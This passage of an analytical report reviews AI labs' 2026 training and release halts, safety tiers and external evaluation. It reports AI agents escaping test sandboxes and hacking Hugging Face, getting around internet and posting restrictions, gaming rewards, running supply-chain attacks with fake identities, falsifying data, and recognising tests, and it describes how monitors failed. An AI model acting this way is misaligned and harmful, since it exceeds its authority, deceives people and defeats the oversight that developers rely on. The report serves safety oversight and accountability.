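In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability on a set of difficult security problems at the time. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents escaped from an isolated test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and took them from its production database. They also got into four accounts on other online services.

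METR reviewed the incident and found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

A release hold could not have prevented this. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was in OpenAI's high tier, and the other was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A training pause would not have helped either, because OpenAI was testing the models at the time. A limit on staff use would probably have failed too. OpenAI had recently built safeguards for staff use of its long-running models, but it left those safeguards off during this evaluation to find out how much the models could do.

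Only a stop that included evaluation would have prevented the intrusion. Meta's 2025 definition of development included evaluation, so its "Stop" might have been broad enough. But the rule would have applied only after Meta had evidence that a model was dangerous, and in this case the testing meant to find that evidence caused the harm. A company therefore needs strong containment in place before it tests a model, based on what it expects the model to be able to do.

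On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside company's test environment had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet, and Anthropic had removed their cyber safeguards for the tests. In one case, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the model stopped its attack after identifying the cloud account it was in as unrelated to the exercise. A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

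Anthropic has since asked outside testers to check before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to monitor the model as it works. It also wants them to confirm that every problem has a solution, because agents that cannot complete a task often look for another way to do it. These precautions apply to models in every tier.

Neither company's tests gave enough warning. Anthropic wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals could, in hindsight, have led it to respond sooner. OpenAI therefore lacked a rule for acting on odd behaviour before anyone had measured how dangerous it was.

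Staff use can also have effects outside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. During one internal exercise, researchers asked it to improve the training of a small language model and post the results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. The public benchmark's instructions said to post results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and posted the results there.

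OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in several record-setting entries. Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another group was testing, also used it and gave credit. The leak was harmless and perhaps useful, but OpenAI could not take it back, and the same would have been true of a dangerous discovery.

OpenAI paused internal deployment of the model after this and similar incidents. Before restoring limited access, it replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new monitoring in place. The monitors caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. One of the missed actions was a command to shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on a machine, which failed only because it timed out. The replay is reasonable evidence that the fixes helped with known failures,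 but OpenAI itself decided which remaining failures were minor.

### The halts of 2026

The table lists the halts that companies announced or the press reported. Several involve reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model practises on simulated tasks and tools called "environments".

| Date and work affected | Trigger | What stopped | Duration | Condition for restart | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
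| February: Mythos Preview | Signs that the model was gaming its rewards | An RL run, which went back three days | Pause not stated; three days of training lost | Changes to the environments | Anthropic |
| April: RL environments | Flawed tasks and accidental training on models' reasoning | All changes to environments in production | About a month | New review and certification of repaired environments | Anthropic |
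| About April: Mythos | Cybersecurity concerns | General public release | Not stated | Not stated | Anthropic |
| Disclosed 20 July: long-horizon model | Misconduct in internal use | Internal deployment | Not stated | New safeguards, tested on past failures | OpenAI |
| July: research prototype | Hugging Face intrusion | Use, including access for research | No end announced | None announced | OpenAI |
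| July: research computers | Hugging Face intrusion | Use of frontier models that could run code or reach the internet | Varied | Separate review of each project | OpenAI |
| Announced 18 August: RL on models meant for release | Hugging Face intrusion | RL training | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | OpenAI |
| August: largest planned RL run | The intrusion and Astra's possible critical rating | That run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements | OpenAI |
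| July and August: cyber evaluations | Unauthorised access during tests | External tests of pre-release models and, briefly, internal ones | Both had resumed by 31 August | Better isolation, monitoring and instructions | Anthropic |
| August: higher-risk RL environments | The same incidents | RL in those environments | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | A system to block escapes; manual review of some environments | Anthropic |
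| 7 August: Astra | OpenAI could not rule out the critical tier | Internal work that fell short of new security controls | Varied; some still paused on 18 August | Compliance with the controls | OpenAI |
| Disclosed in September: Muse agent | Safety and security concerns | Release | Several months, according to Meta | Not known | Meta |
| September: most capable models | An agent in training got around internet restrictions | The affected run, then all other training, evaluation and use with tools | Until 1 October | Repair of the gap and further security tests | OpenAI |
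| Reported 28 September: GPT-6.1 Astra | Failed internal tests of staying within its authorised scope | Planned October release | Not known | Not known | OpenAI |

The last column names companies because they rarely say in their posts who gave the order. OpenAI regularly briefed its board's Safety and Security Committee on the controls it imposed after the intrusion, but did not say that the committee had required them. Governments seem to have had little part in the decisions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official saying OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans.

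Most of these halts were partial. The two-week pause OpenAI announced in August covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Forlini (2026) accurately called this a pause in "some aspects" of training in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI had kept its largest run on hold for longer, but was still doing smaller-scale training and evaluation to check its safeguards.

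The difference between full and partial halts can also make companies' positions look further apart than they are. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's statement of 14 August that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Both statements could be true, since Anthropic stopped only some of the training, but readers of the August 14 statement might not have expected any pause.

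The most complete halt was of the research prototype from the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI deactivated, encrypted and closed to researchers. These measures are close to what Meta promised in 2025 for a critical model. But OpenAI took them in response to the incident, and it has not said which tier the prototype was in.

### Tiers, incidents and failed tests

Only the August restrictions on Astra clearly followed from a tier. OpenAI attributed the hold on its largest run to both the intrusion and the early evidence about Astra. Anthropic's decision not to release Mythos to the public, which Gizmodo dates to around early April, also concerned a dangerous capability, but Gizmodo does not link it to a formal tier.

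Incidents set off most of the other pauses. A company finds it easier to act after an incident than after a worrying test score, because it no longer has to argue about whether the danger is real. An incident also tends to expose a particular fault, such as a gap in a network, and the company can restart once it has fixed it. A critical rating is harder to resolve because the model keeps the dangerous ability, so the company has to judge whether its safeguards can contain it.

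The disadvantage of waiting for an incident is that someone is harmed before anyone acts. The policy can still prevent a catastrophe if smaller accidents come first and people learn from them. The Hugging Face intrusion was serious but did not cause mass harm, so it served as a warning. But a dangerous capability may not appear first in a minor accident, and a biological weapon might give no such warning.

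Signs of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, can lead to a halt that comes earlier and loses less work. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to an imaginary "reviewer" in its code and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the training environments, and continued from a version that had not learned these habits.

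The problem extended beyond one run. By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. It stopped changing its environments for about a month and, during that time, found problems in more than 10% of those in production. The halt applied to changes in the training system, not to training itself, but it may have done more to prevent later harm than some better-known pauses. To study the effects of bad environments, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 that were vulnerable to cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, while Anthropic's production models did not misbehave to the same degree.

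Anthropic's system still let some flawed environments through, in some cases after human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to the July incidents.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also followed an alignment test. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had singled out staying within scope as a strength of the first Astra, so an improvement in one version may not carry over to the next.

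Meta's delay of its Muse agent is the hardest to classify. Zuckerberg attributed it to safety and security concerns, but no test result or condition for ending the delay is publicly known. The Indian Express' disputed account of the launch suggests that Meta may have ended the delay because of competition rather than a passed test.

### Astra reaches the critical tier

Astra is the closest thing so far to a test of the critical tier, because OpenAI had to decide what to do with a model that might have reached its highest level of danger. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical capabilities. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent.

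A model meets OpenAI's critical threshold for cyber capability if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI concluded from further tests that Astra met the threshold. The model scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, but it might have seen some of them during training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two unknown flaws. Working with experts, OpenAI also found that the model could develop complete attacks on a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

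OpenAI rated Astra critical on 1 September and began releasing it on 3 September. The company restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

The release was less hurried than the two-day gap makes it look. OpenAI had been treating Astra as possibly critical for almost four weeks, and its framework allows the release of a critical model if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. On this reading, the tier worked as intended, because it led OpenAI to protect the weights better, delay parts of the model's development and release, and keep dangerous functions from most customers.

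OpenAI also published evidence that its safeguards had improved. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, researchers gave models very hard problems and set up decoy systems that the models could attack to get the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

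These results are encouraging, but the safeguards could still fail. About one jailbreak request in twelve still got past Astra's refusals, so OpenAI depends on its filters and account monitoring to stop a determined attacker. The decoy test shows a large improvement in behaviour, unless Astra recognised the decoys. OpenAI itself chose the tests, ran them, and judged the results good enough for release.

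The main argument that the tier did not bind OpenAI is that some work on Astra continued, under new controls that OpenAI announced on the same day as the possible rating. The framework's halt lasts only until the company has specified its safeguards, so on paper it could begin and end in a single announcement.

The timing also gave the rating little chance to stop anything. OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, four days before it formally declared Astra critical. By the time it issued the rating, it had already decided that the safeguards were adequate. In August it was also rewriting the framework, as Axios reported, while using it to judge its most dangerous model. There is no evidence that OpenAI delayed the formal rating for convenience, and treating the model as possibly critical from 7 August was cautious. Even so, a company that chooses when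 to issue a finding can issue it after the work it would have interrupted.

Meta's 2025 rule would probably have been stricter in August but not in September. A model like Astra might have triggered Meta's temporary pause, but Meta could have released it as a moderate risk after judging the safeguards adequate for the planned release.

Both readings of the Astra case are partly right. The tier evidently changed how OpenAI developed and released the model, but the available evidence does not show that the tier could have blocked its release. A better test would be a critical model with inadequate safeguards. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been one. If this new version was also critical, its failure to stay within its scope would have been a reason under the framework not to release it, because OpenAI's standard for a critical cyber model includes a very high level of alignment. But press reports attribute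 OpenAI's decision to the failed tests, and OpenAI might have made the same decision without the tier.

### How the September pause ended

OpenAI's broadest halt followed another containment failure. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's account of the 20 September incident. An agent in a training run was supposed to answer a research question without using the live internet, but it found a gap in the restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot.

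The harm was slight, but the safeguards failed in two ways. OpenAI's safety case for the run relied on the agent being unable to reach the internet, but it could. A monitor also raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it was expected to. Staff were unsure whether it should have stopped, and ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August, OpenAI had said that its teams were expected to pause an activity if they could not dismiss a highest-priority alert within 30 minutes. It is unclear whether this alert had that priority, but a company that takes hours to stop one run may also struggle to carry out a larger halt quickly.

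OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. OpenAI gave the incident of 20 September as the reason, though the disclosure may have added to the pressure.

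The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on 23 October that OpenAI had ended the pause and restarted training on 1 October. Before restarting, the company blocked internet access and used teams of AI agents to search for ways out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the pause lasted 11 days, which fits a count from the incident. If OpenAI decided on the wider pause on 25 September, as Condon's account implies, most of the affected work stopped for only about six days. OpenAI said it had restarted reinforcement learning and "internal inference", so customers could probably use its released models throughout.

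OpenAI says that before restarting it repaired the original gap and tested its defences, as it had said it would, and that the tests uncovered new problems. It concluded only that it had not found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a harder route that a more capable agent could exploit. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had not verified OpenAI's fixes for other weaknesses that they found in a separate review.

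The pause ended for most models, but OpenAI said it would never resume training the one that had caused it, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour. Abandoning it removed one model with a known problem. Other models trained with similar methods might develop the same habits, so the larger benefit probably came from repairing the environment they all use.

### What the halts cost

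The companies' posts give no financial costs. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not quantify either. The effect on Astra's release is also unclear because OpenAI had not announced a planned release date.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. Because monitoring is a condition for restarting, it continues to use that computing power long after a two-week pause has ended. A company that weighs only the lost weeks against the risk will therefore underestimate the resources the policy requires.

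Anthropic's largest known sacrifice was its employees' time. From early April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, reassigned some researchers, and paused work on most new product features. The teams had to meet strict conditions before returning to their previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic reorganised mainly because its defences were not keeping up with its models, so it might have needed to do this work even if it had never paused any training.

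Customers are affected too, since OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security and work defending computer systems. If these interruptions delay fixes to software flaws, they also reduce the safety benefit of restricting the model.

A broad halt can slow safety research too, because researchers need to run models to study their behaviour and test safeguards. OpenAI tried to limit this slowdown in August by moving safety and alignment projects into its new secure environments first. Anthropic's pause in cyber evaluations also temporarily stopped some of the tests that show how dangerous a model is. A company planning a halt would do well to prepare secure facilities for this work in advance, so that it can stop making a model more capable while still testing whether the model is safe.

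## How outsiders can check a company's assessment

Almost everything the public knows about the halts of 2026 comes from the companies that called them. An outsider who wants more than a company's word could be checking any of four claims, and each needs different evidence:

- **The tier is right.** The outsider needs the model with its safeguards off, the company's own test results, and enough time to look for abilities the company missed.
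- **The mitigations work.** This takes the finished product, with its filters and monitoring running, and permission to attack it.
- **The company followed its procedure.** Dated records have to show when staff finished each test, who approved the tier and who objected. Interviews can fill the gaps.
- **A halt is in force.** The outsider has to know what the company's computers are doing, and has to be sure the company hasn't left some of them out.

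Confirming one claim may provide little evidence for the others. For example, a model that refuses every dangerous request may still be in the wrong tier, and a company can assign the correct tier even if it skipped much of its own procedure.

### Reading what companies publish

Anyone can read a framework and judge whether it makes sense. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) does this, among other things, for nine companies. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Most of it came from public documents, and five of the companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

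| Company | Overall (score out of 4.3) | Safety framework | Risk assessment | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
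| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the first edition published after it removed "Stop". The institute credited Meta with explaining in more detail how it identifies risks, but also listed it among the companies that had weakened or dropped pledges to pause, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A company's grade can therefore improve even as it weakens its promise to halt.

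SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, publishes ratings of companies' frameworks and last updated them in July 2026. It examines how a company identifies and reduces risks, whether the company turns its limits on risk into measurable thresholds, and who is responsible. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence when it graded frameworks, although its own panel decided the scores. Agreement between the two sets of ratings would therefore be weaker confirmation than agreement between fully independent ones.

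Document reviews are good at catching promises that a company has plainly not kept. Z.ai, then called Zhipu.ai, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 and agreed to publish a framework by early 2025. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Z.ai still had none. But the institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. A company could therefore get a good grade for an excellent framework that it ignores.

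The documents can also change after people have relied on them. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the model, six days after Astra's release. The revision clarified how the test with decoy systems, which Astra had passed perfectly, related to the model's training and to the Hugging Face incident. It also expanded the warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. People who read the card on the day of release had less reason to doubt the test result.

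### Testing released models

Once a model is public, anyone with an account can try to get past its safeguards, but measuring what the model could do without them is much harder. When Meta compared Muse Spark with its rivals, it gave no chemical and biological capability scores for Claude Opus 4.6 because the model had refused so many of the questions. A university laboratory using the public interface would probably have the same problem, with fewer resources to solve it.

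When a company publishes a model's weights, testers can avoid this problem by training the refusals away. In its framework, Meta mentions independent inspection by the wider community as an advantage of open models. Meta has kept Muse Spark's weights private, which is safer but prevents outsiders from checking the model's high rating for chemical and biological risk this way. Tests on published weights also come too late to influence the release.

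### Testing before release

In the summary of its Muse Spark safety report, Meta describes Apollo Research's work as independent third-party testing but doesn't say who chose the tests, how long Apollo had, or whether Apollo saw anything beyond the model's answers. Readers need those details to judge how much weight to give Apollo's finding about the model's awareness of tests. In its framework, Meta commits to describing the access it gives external evaluators in reports of this kind.

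Meta dated the full report 28 April, 20 days after it announced the model. Its staff could follow up on Apollo's finding before launch, but outsiders could not study the follow-up until people were already using the model. Another group of outside testers found a handful of ways around the safeguards, and Meta fixed most of them in the Meta AI product before launch.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had unusually good access to Astra. It tested the model before release with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking requests, switched off. To find out whether Astra would attack targets outside its assignment, AISI gave it difficult security problems to solve in an environment where other models simulated the internet, so no real system was at risk.

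Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often requested permission first. The automated reply was to use its best judgement, which Astra sometimes treated as approval.

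OpenAI included results from AISI's tests in the system card on 3 September. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI left the outside findings out of the launch announcement, which presented Astra as careful about the limits of its tasks. AISI published its own account on 28 September, 25 days after the release. A customer who read the whole card could have learned of the problem on the first day, but most customers probably read only the announcement.

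The results depended heavily on the instructions. According to the system card, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they prohibited it. The 29.2% evidently comes from a different set of runs. If AISI had been able to run only the version with the prohibition, it would have reported that Astra stayed within its limits in 99.6% of runs. AISI seems to have designed the test and varied the instructions itself, which is why the more worrying result came out.

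Access to the model is not enough if the tester has too little time. Apollo had three days with Astra before the model's release. In one research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra never did so in 20,000 further runs with instructions that explained the harm false data could cause. Normally, 20,000 runs without a failure would give 95% confidence that the true rate was below about one in 6,700.

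But Astra showed awareness of being in a test in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at another. Apollo said that, because of this awareness and the short testing window, the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model being aligned. Running the test another 20,000 times would only have measured more precisely how Astra behaves when it may suspect a test. AISI named the same weakness as the main limitation of its own results. A model that knows it is in a simulation may also attack more freely, so the measured rates could be too high or too low.

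Outside testers have had more success checking Astra's tier. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, whereas OpenAI reported complete attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. Irregular's results confirm that Astra was a large advance but leave some doubt about whether it met the critical threshold. OpenAI chose the more cautious rating, so the disagreement is not alarming.

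AISI's next tests suggest the caution was justified. On 1 December it published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network's research section in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

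AISI openly reported the limits of this test. It had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and one important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The test is therefore good evidence of what the models can do, but it does not show whether OpenAI's safeguards would have stopped a customer from doing it.

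The results again appeared after release. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, but the company put the model on sale two weeks before AISI published. AISI had expected to use the new range for several months, but the models beat it at the first attempt. Government tests can go out of date as quickly as companies' own tests.

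### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face intrusion arose too early in development for a test of the finished model shortly before release to have caught it. It argues that outside evaluators need the same access as employees. Much of the risk depends on whether a company's monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning, and neither is visible in the model itself. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do such evaluations, but the intrusion supports the argument, since one of the models involved was not meant for release and might never have had a pre-release test.

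METR and Redwood Research documented the intrusion using inside information. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR was brought in to examine it, so OpenAI presumably agreed to the scope of the work. METR counted the messages the agents exchanged, so it must have had their records. The groups published on 26 August, about six weeks after the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI released Astra. Their reports came too late for the models that caused the harm, but before OpenAI's next major release they gave the public an account that did not depend on the company alone.

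The two groups had meanwhile tried a closer arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August, each had a researcher examine how OpenAI monitored its agents, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, and OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its working safeguards. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October.

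On 12 September, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The two companies have since differed in how far they have carried out these commitments.

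Anthropic has largely kept its promise for one organisation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team this access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

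METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may require redactions.

OpenAI moved later and more cautiously, signing agreements with METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, while Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and set its own priorities within that run.

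Apollo's job is to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI limits Apollo's access to agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

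| Arrangement | People and period | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | One researcher each, 21 July to 11 August | Code, documents and some technical staff, on devices that stayed on the premises | Broad summary; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, announced 15 October | Roughly that of the company's risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto; it may require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
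| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, agreed in November | Agreed models, training data and records; staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, and Apollo may explain how this affects its conclusions |

Critics think OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects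 to deepen the arrangements over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI has plausibly met its commitment under the accord but not the stronger one Altman made on 12 September. That seems right, because an employee who could discuss company business only with approved colleagues would not have normal access. Still, the agreements let outsiders study models in training, which a pre-release test does not allow. Apollo will probably not finish before mid-March 2027, four months from mid-November, and OpenAI may have released further models by then.

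Meta has also signed the White House accord. No pledge by Meta to embed evaluators had surfaced by early December 2026, though it may have made one that drew little notice. The risk findings for Muse Wonder that Pogorelec reported in October were Meta's own.

### Compliance reviews and levels of assurance

Embedded evaluators mostly study models and safeguards. Checking whether a company has followed its own procedure is closer to auditing. In 2025, Homewood and colleagues proposed third-party compliance reviews, in which an independent party checks whether a frontier AI company is complying with its safety framework. They described minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions so that a company could start small.

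A review of this kind could settle some questions that Meta's published documents leave open. A reviewer who saw the framework's drafts and the dates of the test runs would know whether Meta set its limit on harmful actions before or after it saw Muse Spark's score, which fell just below that limit. The reviewer could also check whether the two named officers assigned the model's tier before anyone tested the safeguards, and whether either officer received an objection.

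Other promises are too vague to audit. No reviewer could say whether Meta had kept catastrophic risks "within acceptable levels" without knowing what level is acceptable. Meta's requirement for validated safeguards is easier to check, because a validation leaves records. The Future of Life Institute has recommended that Meta create a way of auditing its framework and make its thresholds measurable. Measurable thresholds would make the audits much more useful.

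Audits also vary in thoroughness, and readers need to know how thorough a given audit was. In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, proposed a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular systems. At the highest, auditors continuously verify a company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them.

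A scale like this would stop companies from describing very different exercises with the same words. Apollo's three days with Astra and METR's open-ended presence at Anthropic can both be called "independent evaluation". Neither is close to the highest level, because the evaluators still depend largely on records the company maintains. Such evaluations may be enough to find honest mistakes, but they are a weak defence against a company that deliberately breaks its promise and hides it.

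### Proving that training has stopped

Deliberate concealment matters most when a company claims to have halted training. A release hold is easy to check because customers can see which models are available. A training halt is harder to check because a data centre may look the same from outside whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one. OpenAI probably kept its released models running for customers throughout its September pause, so even its electricity records might have shown little change.

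The size of the run makes a large difference. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 operations, the amount at which Meta automatically counts a model as frontier. If the company has 100,000 chips and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run takes:

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

An assessor with complete records for those chips could hardly miss it. But a further round of training that needed only 1% as many operations could run on 10,000 chips in less than three days. If that round used reinforcement learning, it would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary use, because the model would spend much of the time attempting tasks, similar to what it does for customers.

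Figures on how busy the chips are will therefore not be enough. An assessor would need logs showing which team ran which program on which machines. Checkpoints, the dated copies of a model that engineers save during training, would also help. On the first day of a halt, the company could give the assessor a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. If the code still matched when work resumed, the assessor would know that nobody had trained that copy.

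The company might still have trained another copy, or moved the work to machines missing from the logs. To rule that out, the assessor would need a list of all the chips the company owns or rents, and a way to check it against records the company does not control, such as a cloud provider's bills. This is much more than any company is known to have offered.

METR's agreement with OpenAI would provide part of the evidence. According to Mowshowitz, who quotes the terms, METR will be able to sample checkpoints and training records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A gap in their dates would support a claim that the run had paused. But METR's first assessment covers only that run, so it could not show whether OpenAI had continued work outside that run. Logs of this kind would also show whether OpenAI stopped most of its frontier work in September for 11 days or about six.

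Staff could often supply information missing from the logs. Training a frontier model involves many people, and an assessor who interviewed several of them separately could compare their accounts. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. A company might limit the value of such interviews, though. Under the terms of its pilot, Apollo cannot publish a finding based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a supposedly halted run had continued, an assessor under these terms could not report this without that confirmation or independent evidence. The assessor could still report that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, which would be some warning. Interviews can also miss things, because even a candid engineer may not know what another team is doing.

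A whistleblower can expose a broken halt, but the absence of one proves much less. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is secretly continuing to train, and that if it is, there is a 50% chance that an employee will say so within six months. If nobody speaks, the outsider should lower the estimate to:

(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) = 0.11, or 11%

If employees are afraid to speak and the chance of exposure is only 10%, six months of silence lowers the estimate from 20% to about 18%. Protecting whistleblowers therefore also helps an honest company, because its employees' silence becomes stronger evidence. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. On that evidence, silence from Meta's employees would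 only weakly support a claim that the company had stopped training.

### Secrecy, security and dependence

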